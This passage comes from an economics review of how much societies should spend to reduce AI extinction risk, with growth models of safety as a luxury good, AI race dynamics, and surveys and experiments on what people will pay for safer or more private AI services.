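The price of safety work affects the estimate about as much as the elasticity does. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 adds 9 points to the estimate, and holding the price down adds 10. In the worst case, a society twice as rich spends almost nothing, because each project costs twice as much but people's willingness to pay has less than doubled.

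The price of safety research could plausibly rise or fall as GDP grows. Safety researchers could earn high pay elsewhere, so their wages probably rise with the economy, as nurses' wages do in Baumol's account of health costs. But if AI learns to do safety research, the price could fall.

However, the approximation exaggerates the effect of price on spending because it is accurate only for small amounts. Solving Jones's full equation for the same cases, with γ set equal to the elasticity, gives the following results.

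| Income elasticity | Share before income doubles | Share after, price unchanged | Removable risk eliminated | Share after, price rises with GDP | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 7.6% | 65% | 5.4% | 31% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 9.7% | 74% | 9.4% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 8.8% | 11.6% | 80% | 12.8% | 59% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 84% | 15.8% | 67% |

The elasticity now largely determines whether the safety share rises. Price has less effect on the share, and at high elasticities a society spends more when safety work is expensive, because cheap safety work removes most of the risk for less money. But the share alone is a poor guide to whether growth makes a society safer, since price still greatly affects how much risk is removed. At an elasticity of 0.5, a society that eliminated about half of the removable risk before its income doubled eliminates 65 percent afterward if the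 price of safety work is unchanged, but only 31 percent if the price rises with GDP.

Jones's choice of γ = 2 puts him in the bottom row. This is Kaplow's puzzle again, because the usual elasticities of 0.5 to 1 imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8, as Lashkari notes. The choice of γ hardly affects how much to spend at today's income, because Jones takes the value of a life directly from government practice, but it strongly affects whether the share of income spent grows as income rises. The low elasticity estimates suggest that the share would stay flat or fall.

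### What people would pay to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can choose an AI-run economy that grows very fast but may end in extinction. With γ at 1.5, growth of 30 percent a year and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would build the AI only if the immediate, one-time risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent.

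They then ask what the planner would pay if development couldn't be stopped. Even with γ at 1, which makes extra wealth more attractive, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If there is instead a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption.

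These figures are less extreme than they sound. In an economy growing at 30 percent a year, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up 87.5 percent of it is roughly like delaying growth by seven years, although the first few years would be very hard. The figures are also the most the planner would pay for complete safety. They don't measure how much safety money can buy, so they can't serve as a budget.

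Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 71 percent of consumption to avoid the 10 percent risk if the economy grows by 5 percent a year, and 91 percent if it grows by 40 percent. People who expect to be rich have more to lose, so the prospect of rapid growth can raise willingness to pay before anyone's income has risen. Jones leaves this effect out of his main case, which makes his estimate more conservative. Both papers use a standard utility function to describe attitudes to extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and advise caution about their results.

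### A government budget for preventing catastrophes

A more practical approach is to check whether specific measures pass the cost-benefit test that governments apply to road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do this for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They put the risk of a global catastrophe from these sources at about 1.85 percent over the next decade, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

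They estimate that their list of measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the transport department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Their best guess is that the measures would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, with benefits more than five times the costs.

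Most of this budget would go to pandemic defences. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Jones and his critics could probably agree on this modest case for spending.

The two estimates differ mainly in how much they assume each dollar reduces the risk. On Jones's main assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. They think the first few projects are very effective and that returns then diminish steeply, partly because safety measures overlap. For example, if safer laboratories and better detection of new diseases would each halve the risk from an engineered pandemic, the first one introduced might lower it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the second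 only from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent.

If Shulman and Thornley are right, growing wealth may not raise the share spent on safety much. A richer society would add projects further down the list, but each would reduce the risk by less than the one before. They also think some projects too expensive for one country would be worthwhile for several countries sharing the cost.

### Guesses about risk and effectiveness

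The main evidence on the size of the risk is expert opinion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The question also covered permanent human disempowerment and was not limited to the next decade, so these figures can't be used directly in Jones's model. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the answers, including question wording, and cites critics who think the survey's questions took existential risk as their starting point. Growiec and Prettner report that skilled forecasters gave a much lower figure of 0.38 percent.

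With the units corrected and the other assumptions of Jones's main case unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. That threshold lies between the forecasters' estimate and the researchers', so whether any spending is worthwhile in his model depends on which estimate is used.

Jones replies that nobody needs an exact figure to know that current spending is too low. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. This argument is persuasive for small budgets, because even a tiny reduction in risk would justify them, but it is much weaker for spending several percent of GDP. Lashkari raises the possibility that a careful government should plan for the worse end of the range when it doesn't know the odds, which would favour more spending.

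Effectiveness is even harder to estimate than risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter noted that many people who work on AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. Jones's model includes effectiveness only as an assumption, and it doesn't allow more spending to increase risk. A bigger budget could increase risk if some safety work speeds up AI development.

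### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to risks much larger than the small ones it is meant for, since $100,000 is more than a year's income for most people. He partly addresses this by treating each further dollar of lost consumption as a greater loss than the last. In his main case, this and diminishing returns to that spending reduce optimal spending from 40 percent of GDP in the approximation to 15.8 percent in the full model.

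A deeper problem is that the method values extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. Chevalier tests this against US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that a programme costing about $3 billion lowered Americans' risk over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do this work.

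The low figure is what the government paid per life, and if deflecting asteroids is cheap, the government may have been willing to pay far more. The figure therefore does not necessarily mean that people care little about extinction. Chevalier's interpretation assumes that further spending would have saved lives at the same price, which she acknowledges may not be true. She also suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities. Even so, the asteroid programme is a useful warning, because a rich country with strong public support for protection spent little, and most other countries spent almost nothing and benefited anyway.

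There are also reasons to value preventing extinction more highly than Jones does. Shulman and Thornley think death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than death in a car crash, much as some agencies have recommended placing a higher value on avoiding deaths from cancer. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. When Jones includes them in one version of his model, optimal spending nearly doubles, to 29.5 percent of GDP.

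### How much money safety work can absorb

One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. Spending that share on safety would have roughly matched all US investment in AI when Lashkari discussed Jones's paper. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that in 2022 only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The field has grown since then, but $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 researchers even at $1 million each.

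A sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise the pay of the few people who already know how to do the work, so a larger safety share might buy little extra protection. Training more researchers would help, but it takes years, and Jones's main case allows only ten years.

A society can also give up income for safety without funding research. The 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was mostly lost output, and very little of it went to scientists. Similarly, a society could give up some growth for AI safety by developing AI more slowly or, as Jones suggests, by concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medical research. A shortage of researchers would not limit how much it could give up this way.

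But slowing down requires coordination. Jones told Gilson that each AI company may think it is safer than its rivals and should therefore stay in the race. Chevalier similarly warns that if the United States restrained its own AI industry, other countries might take more risks, especially poorer ones, where extra income is worth more.

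## A growth model in which richer societies buy more safety

Jones's estimate of how much to spend on reducing AI extinction risk takes today's income as given. To find out how the share spent on safety changes as income grows, we need a model in which technology makes people richer but also endangers them. Jones had built two such models before he made his estimate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner built the one behind the claim that safety is a luxury.

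Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) treats invention as Russian roulette, in which each new technology raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. If γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1, the best policy is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop, because more consumption is no longer worth the risk. Inventors can also work on safety technology instead of ordinary technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the result a "pivot to safety", in which a society that is rich enough accepts slower growth for better odds of survival.

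In an example from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), people run a dangerous AI for 40 years. They stop once the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, they stop when the multiple reaches 10. If it starts at 6, this takes 40 years when γ is 1 but only four and a half years when γ is 2. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, notes Jones's main exception, that people might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer.

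### The model

Aschenbrenner (2020) examined the choice between ordinary and safety technology and found that, under moderate assumptions, extinction risk first rises and then falls as the economy grows, a pattern called the existential risk Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's early draft also shows that spending a constant share of output on safety keeps risk constant only in the special case where the danger does not depend on the size of the economy.

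Trammell and Aschenbrenner simplified the model in December 2024. Technology, A, is the most that people could consume, and it grows by a fixed percentage each year. An imaginary planner chooses x, the fraction of A that people actually consume, so consumption is C = A·x. The rest, 1 − x, is the safety share, which includes both spending on things like pandemic detection and the output a society loses by banning dangerous production methods.

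The hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. In the worked example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and so does the hazard. The hazard falls because β is greater than α. If it were not, the planner could avoid an eventual catastrophe only by cutting consumption towards zero.

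A constant safety share does not keep the hazard from rising in this model. With x fixed, the hazard grows as fast as technology, so it doubles every 35 years at 2 percent growth.

The safety share is hard to measure. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is probably much larger, because Ord's figure leaves out the cost of regulation and many projects that also guard against smaller disasters.

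### Why the planner waits before sacrificing anything

The planner wants people to enjoy as much satisfaction as possible over time, but values satisfaction less the later it comes, at a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Raising x by 1 percent gives people 1 percent more to consume this year and raises the hazard by β percent. At the best choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

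The left side measures the satisfaction from a proportional increase in consumption. On the right, v is the value of civilisation's future. As long as the left side is larger when x is 1, the planner sacrifices nothing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and growth at 2 percent a year. They start the simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose δ̄ so that the hazard in 2024 is about 0.1 percent a year. For 2024, the left side of the condition is then about 0.33 and the right side about 0.15, so the first sacrifice for safety would cost about twice as much as it is worth.

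The table shows how the planner's choices change over time. The figures are approximate and were calculated from the model's equations, with technology and consumption in 2024 set to 1.

| Year | Technology | Share given up for safety | Consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 1.6 | 0% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
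| 2249 | 90 | 92% | 7.6 | 0.07% |

In this model, safety is an extreme luxury good. The share of potential output spent on it rises from zero to 71 percent within a century of the turning point, then keeps rising towards 100 percent. Consumption still grows, because technology grows faster than the sacrifices made for safety.

In the long run, x falls by 1.2 percent a year. Technology raises the hazard by 2 percent a year and the falling x lowers it by 2.4 percent, for a net fall of 0.4 percent. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year.

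A hazard that falls by 0.4 percent a year takes 173 years to halve. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onward is about 65 percent, and more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the hazard has peaked. The danger along the Kuznets curve in this example therefore lasts a very long time, mostly while society is much richer than it is today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it is unappealing for the hazard to rise only while society spends nothing on safety. This happens because the first dollar of safety spending has a limited effect in their formula. If the first few dollars were extremely effective, the planner would spend something from the beginning, but the long-run results would stay the same. So the zeros in the table are no reason to think the right amount to spend today is zero.

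### Why survival depends on γ

The planner's condition also explains why γ has to be above 1. When γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows. The value of the future eventually stops growing, because there is a limit to how satisfied people can get. The hazard then has to keep falling for the two sides of the condition to stay equal, and it falls fast enough that total risk over all future time is finite.

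If γ is below 1, satisfaction has no upper limit, and C^(1−γ) and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level. The planner sacrifices more and more, but only enough to offset the growing danger.

| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | zero |
| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/time | zero |
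| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | about 65% |

The middle row shows that a falling hazard is not always enough to ensure survival. When the hazard equals 1 divided by the number of years elapsed, the chance of survival halves every time that number doubles, as from year 1,000 to year 2,000.

Below the threshold, growth can even shorten civilisation's lifespan. At γ = 0.5, once the hazard has levelled off, catastrophe comes after about 200 years on average, compared with about 4,000 years for a society that stayed at 1949 technology.

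Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their γ of 1.5 from research on saving, working hours and other economic behaviour. By Kaplow's formula, this implies a current income elasticity of about 1.75 for the value of a statistical life. Many of the elasticities measured from wages and surveys imply a γ below 1, in which case the model predicts that catastrophe is certain. A defender could reply that the long-run result depends on how people value money at incomes far above today's, which nobody has observed, but the optimistic conclusion is then an extrapolation.

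### What faster growth changes

The long-run rates are all proportional to the growth of technology.

| Growth of technology | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Hazard | Years for the hazard to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.2% | +0.8% | −0.4% | 173 |
| 10% | −6% | +4% | −2% | 35 |
| 30% | −18% | +12% | −6% | 12 |

The safety share depends mainly on how advanced technology is, not on how quickly society got there. At 10 percent growth from 2024, the planner would give up about 71 percent of potential output for safety after 25 years instead of 125. Society would spend a fifth as long at each level of technology, so total risk would fall to a fifth or less, and the chance of survival would rise from 65 percent to at least 92 percent. People living through the acceleration might still think it was a mistake, because the hazard would at first rise much faster than before.

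Smaller accelerations have small effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a sudden leap in 2024 that brings forward ten years of progress, raising technology by 22 percent. Society skips those ten years' combined risk of about 1.1 percent, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard by a tenth in every year from 2024 onward would add nearly 3 points. Even in a model that favours growth, modest progress on safety can raise the chance of survival more than a decade of general progress does.

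If technology stops improving, the hazard stays at some positive level forever, and catastrophe eventually follows. Survival is possible even if growth keeps slowing, but with these parameters technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time.

All of these results assume that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that bringing forward engineered viruses but not vaccines could raise total risk. This limitation is important for AI, which may improve some technologies much sooner than others.

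### Risk from developing new technology

In the model so far, the danger comes from having a technology, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as training an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Moving faster reduces the time society spends exposed to state risk, but it does not reduce the number of dangerous experiments.

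The model adds transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1 and policy does not respond, speed makes no difference to total risk, as in Jones's Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk for half as many years, so total risk doubles. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts total risk by 29 percent.

Acceleration looks better when a planner responds to risk. Once sacrifices for safety have begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the 2024 example as long as ζ is below 5. This result relies on the generous assumption that one safety measure protects against all the experiments under way at the time. Testing sewage for new diseases fits that assumption, since one system can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner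 say that their model exaggerates this advantage of acceleration, and that acceleration would probably not lower transition risk in many other plausible models.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this problem more weight in their revised version of December 2025. In 2024 they had concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. They now conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk. They also distinguish more clearly between two benefits of growth: it brings technical solutions sooner, and it makes people willing to pay more for safety.

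An example shows why there can be a best speed. Suppose society needs 50 years at its normal pace to get through a dangerous stage of technology. State risk is 0.1 percent a year, or about 5 percent over the 50 years. Transition risk totals 1 percent at the normal pace and rises in proportion to speed.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal pace | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
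| Normal | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Twice normal | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Four times normal | 1.25% | 4% | 5.25% |
| Eight times normal | 0.6% | 8% | 8.6% |

Speeding up helps at first, but a society moving at eight times the normal pace would be safer if it slowed down. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the December 2025 version of the paper, quotes a passage saying that the safest growth rate can be finite, yet tells executives that risk "is outrun." The paper supports the claim that stopping forever is dangerous when state risk exists, but it does not show that AI companies are currently moving too slowly.

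### Whether consumption or technology drives the risk

The philosopher David Thorstad discusses the Kuznets curve in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing extinction. He argues that reducing extinction risk this century has enormous value only if the risk later becomes very low. Many people think it has that value because humanity could have a very long future, but if every century is as dangerous as this one, a civilisation that survives this century will probably not last much longer. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the danger will pass.

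In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption drives risk. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology. A rich society that cares about safety might consume less and still be in danger from engineered viruses or AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model answers this objection. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the planner can lower the hazard by restricting how people use technology. This is an improvement, but much of the answer depends on assuming that β is greater than α, which means that a society can always offset new dangers without consuming less than before. Their formula also lets the planner bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If even 0.01 percent a year were impossible to remove, catastrophe would eventually be certain at any level of wealth. Jones is more pessimistic on this point in his spending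 estimate, where he assumes that half of the risk from AI would remain however much was spent.

### Rivalry and the missing planner

No single planner decides how much the world sacrifices for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say that their result holds only to the extent that actual policy eventually balances the costs and benefits of safety as a planner would. In their example of what can happen otherwise, safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happens to technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of survival is about 14 percent, but if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, total risk becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

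Free riding alone would greatly reduce the chance of survival in the 2024 example. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, each responsible for a tenth of the danger, and each counts only the harm to its own citizens. Each then gives the future a tenth as much weight as the planner does. By the model's equations, sacrifices begin around 2130 instead of 2049, and the chance of survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent. Wealth still makes these countries safer in the end, but they run far more risk before then.

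Military rivalry could keep societies from becoming any safer as they get richer. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that introduced Aschenbrenner's model in 2019, argued that fear of being conquered can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are." This is a stronger objection than free riding, because getting richer reduces the value of another dollar of consumption but not the value of avoiding conquest.

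To include this motive in the planner's condition, suppose that raising x by 1 percent also lowers a country's yearly chance of conquest by 0.002 percentage points, and that conquest would be as bad for it as extinction. With β at 2, the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year, however rich the country becomes, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Countries could escape this only by making the rivalry less dangerous, for example through a treaty they can verify.

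Economists have begun to model AI races directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends on market structure, resource limits and institutions as well as technical questions, because all of these affect how competitors divide their effort between speed and safety. Income growth can leave these conditions unchanged, as when two equally matched companies both become twice as rich and remain equally matched.

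Currie (2026) is more hopeful about wealth in a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*. Competitors who race to raise their consumption eventually stop once they are rich enough, although often later than would be best for everyone. A leader far ahead of its rivals may also be able to take the ideal amount of care and still win. This is compatible with the forum commenter's view, because Currie's racers want consumption, while the commenter's countries want security. Growth would do more to end a race for profits than a race for military power, and which motive dominates in AI is an empirical question.

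Growiec and Prettner also expect risk to follow a Kuznets curve unless something like a lack of coordination prevents it. For AI, the main dispute is whether such an obstacle exists.

### Whether the danger comes before the income

In the 2024 example, the wealth effect unfolds over centuries. Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over the next 20 to 100. If the danger comes within a decade or two, society will face it with roughly its current wealth and attitudes.

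*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows how large the mismatch could be, using an extreme scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are the group's judgments. They imply an average hazard about 500 times the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. Over 18 months, growth of 2 percent a year would raise income by 3 percent and willingness to pay for safety by about 5 percent. Even growth of 30 percent a year would only about double willingness to pay.

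Part of the reply is that society does not have to wait until it is richer. In the 2024 example, the planner does nothing at first both because people are poor and because the hazard is low. At 2024 income, the planner would start making sacrifices once the hazard passed roughly 0.24 percent a year, and would immediately give up most of society's consumption if faced with the hazard in Gan's scenario. The outcome would then depend on whether governments recognise the danger in time and whether safety work can reduce it within months, and income has little to do with either.

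The prospect of growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety before the growth arrives, but this effect is modest in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. With γ at 1.5, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited future wealth would raise the value of the future by at most about 40 percent from its 2024 level.

A commenter raises a related criticism in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 paper. The commenter suspects that the case for faster growth fails if AI makes the peak of the risk curve high enough. Society could lower the peak instead of rushing past it, by spending a larger share of its resources on safety while the economy grows at the same rate. The commenter thinks this is mostly what people who work on existential risk are already trying to do.

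## What individuals pay for safer AI services

Economists assume in their models that people would give up income to be safer from AI. People face a small version of this choice when a safer AI service costs more, or when stricter rules would slow progress. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI safety, but few researchers have tested how much people would pay for it, and the experiments that do so have so far been about privacy.

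### Polls that carry no price

In a June 2026 online poll of 1,007 people, 78 percent of likely American voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, which 8 percent chose (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had 86 percent support.

Voters commit no money when they answer polls like this, and one who would pay $5 a year for an off switch counts the same as one who would pay $500. The poll does not report results by income, and doing so would reveal little about income's effect, because support is already at 86 percent and has little room to rise as voters get richer.

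The answers also depend on the alternative offered. Fifty-seven percent of respondents chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules. That fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

Some polls do include a trade-off. Gallup found that about 80 percent of American adults want to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. The nonprofit Fathom got a more mixed result when it restated safety principles with their trade-offs. Trust and accountability stayed popular, but Fathom's *AI Governance* concludes that consensus breaks down where American competitiveness is at risk.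 Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) adds that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it meant ceding some American control.

These polls may disagree because they describe the tradeoff vaguely. Respondents who are given a phrase like "even if it slows innovation" have to guess whether the delay is a month or a decade, and some might accept only the shorter one.

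### Income and support for regulation

The best polling evidence on income comes from a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and found that support for regulating AI rose with income, age and education.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, who enforced them, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first. This preference was weaker among elite respondents, meaning those with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs. So richer people may be more supportive of having rules but no more willing to give up innovation for them. The elite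 comparison was exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of income from that of education or occupation.

The preference for safety was weakest in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in less developed countries care more about growth, which would fit the idea that safety is a luxury. But South Africans are poorer than the Chinese on average and had a stronger preference for safety, so income is at best part of the explanation.

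This type of survey could easily measure willingness to pay if each hypothetical regulation also came with a yearly tax. Researchers could then calculate how much extra tax people would accept for a regulation that puts safety first.

### A choice experiment on privacy

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people at the AI company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

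The analysis assumes that each feature and each dollar of price adds to or subtracts from a plan's appeal. The value of a feature is then:

value of a feature = effect of the feature on appeal ÷ effect of one dollar on appeal

Each extra dollar in price lowered the chance that someone chose a plan by about 1 percentage point. A promise of no human review raised that chance by 11.6 points, so the promise was worth about as much as an $11 discount.

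| Guarantee | Value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | little change | little change |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

For the two privacy guarantees, the values rise with the sensitivity of the task, which suggests that people considered what they would get. The ranking is therefore more believable than the dollar amounts. Nobody had to pay, and Zou describes the figures as relative valuations. The calculation also leaves out cases where people chose neither plan, so the figures describe people who would take some subscription.

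Together the three guarantees add up to $20.63 a month. That looks high compared with the results of *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people would pay for AI agents that carry out tasks. The median monthly amount was $8.99 for help at work, $5 for help with health or personal finance, and $2 for mental health support. The samples and methods differ, but most people probably wouldn't pay more for the three guarantees than for the assistant itself.

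Reported behavior also suggests a lower willingness to pay. Only 18 percent of the users in Zou's survey had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, although more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Ignorance may explain part of this gap, since about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Users who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowing made a bigger difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

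Zou does not report the dollar values by income. Users with higher incomes took slightly fewer protective steps, other things being equal, but four of the five steps counted, such as deleting a chat history, require effort rather than money. A richer user might skip them and still be willing to pay more for a private service.

### Bidding for protection against data leaks

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recruited 610 people online to shop on a simulated website, with small amounts of real money at stake. Participants earned coins, and 50 coins were worth $1. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins. A basket personalised by AI earned 35, but participants who chose it had to share data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. If it leaked, the algorithm would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase.

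Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. The researchers also varied whether the leak would expose participants' answers about preferences such as patience and attitude to risk, or their age, gender and income range. A comparison group faced the same possible charge from a random lottery, with no leak.

About half of the participants chose the AI basket when they knew the odds, whether the risk came from a data leak or a monetary lottery. When the odds were unknown, 56 percent chose it in the lottery group, but only 42 percent did when preference data could leak and 34 percent when personal details could. Unknown odds seem to deter people more when the risk is to their privacy than when it is to their money.

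Participants then bid from 0 to 30 coins for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A computer drew a random number from the same range, and anyone who bid at least that number got the label and paid the number drawn. Someone who bid 18 would pay 10 if the computer drew 10, and would not get the label if it drew 25. Because the bid never changes the price, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them.

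People who had chosen the AI basket bid an average of 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) for the privacy label, and the others bid 13.6 coins (27 cents). The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could take the standard basket instead, which paid only 15 coins less. Erlei and colleagues conclude that demand for trustworthy privacy labels is strong and that users will even overpay for them.

There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, bids were about the same in the lottery group, where there was no leak to prevent, so most of each bid probably reflects a wish to avoid an uncertain charge. Second, 15 coins is also the middle of the permitted range, so people who bid at random would average 15. An average close to the ideal bid therefore does not show that people had worked out what the label was worth.

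The clearest sign that people valued privacy itself came when the researchers told them whether a leak had happened and let them change their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins (6 to 7 cents), while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. Experiencing harm raised willingness to pay with no change in income, much as accidents can raise spending on safety.

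Erlei and colleagues recorded participants' income ranges but did not report bids by income. Even if they had, the experiment would have been a weak test of income's effect, since almost anyone can afford 35 cents. They also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a small premium for better privacy.

### Labels that certify trustworthy AI

A certification label is one way for a seller to show users who can't inspect a model that it is safe. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them from 0 to 100, then showed them a label based on an independent audit and asked again. For high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller for uses such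 as recommending music. The same people gave both ratings, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Newer experiments avoid this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) did this with imaginary systems, including one that screens job applications. The table shows how much a label raised people's intention to use the system, measured on a seven-point scale.

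| Participants | Label | Increase in intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media and messages | simple | 1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | simple | 2.21 |
| 232, recruited the same way | lists the requirements | 2.46 |
| 846, chosen to represent the British population | lists the requirements | about 0.55 |

The effect was much smaller in the representative sample, which is the best guide to the general public. Even this smaller effect may partly be a penalty for lacking a label, because the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received one. People who saw a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, so certification could hurt uncertified competitors.

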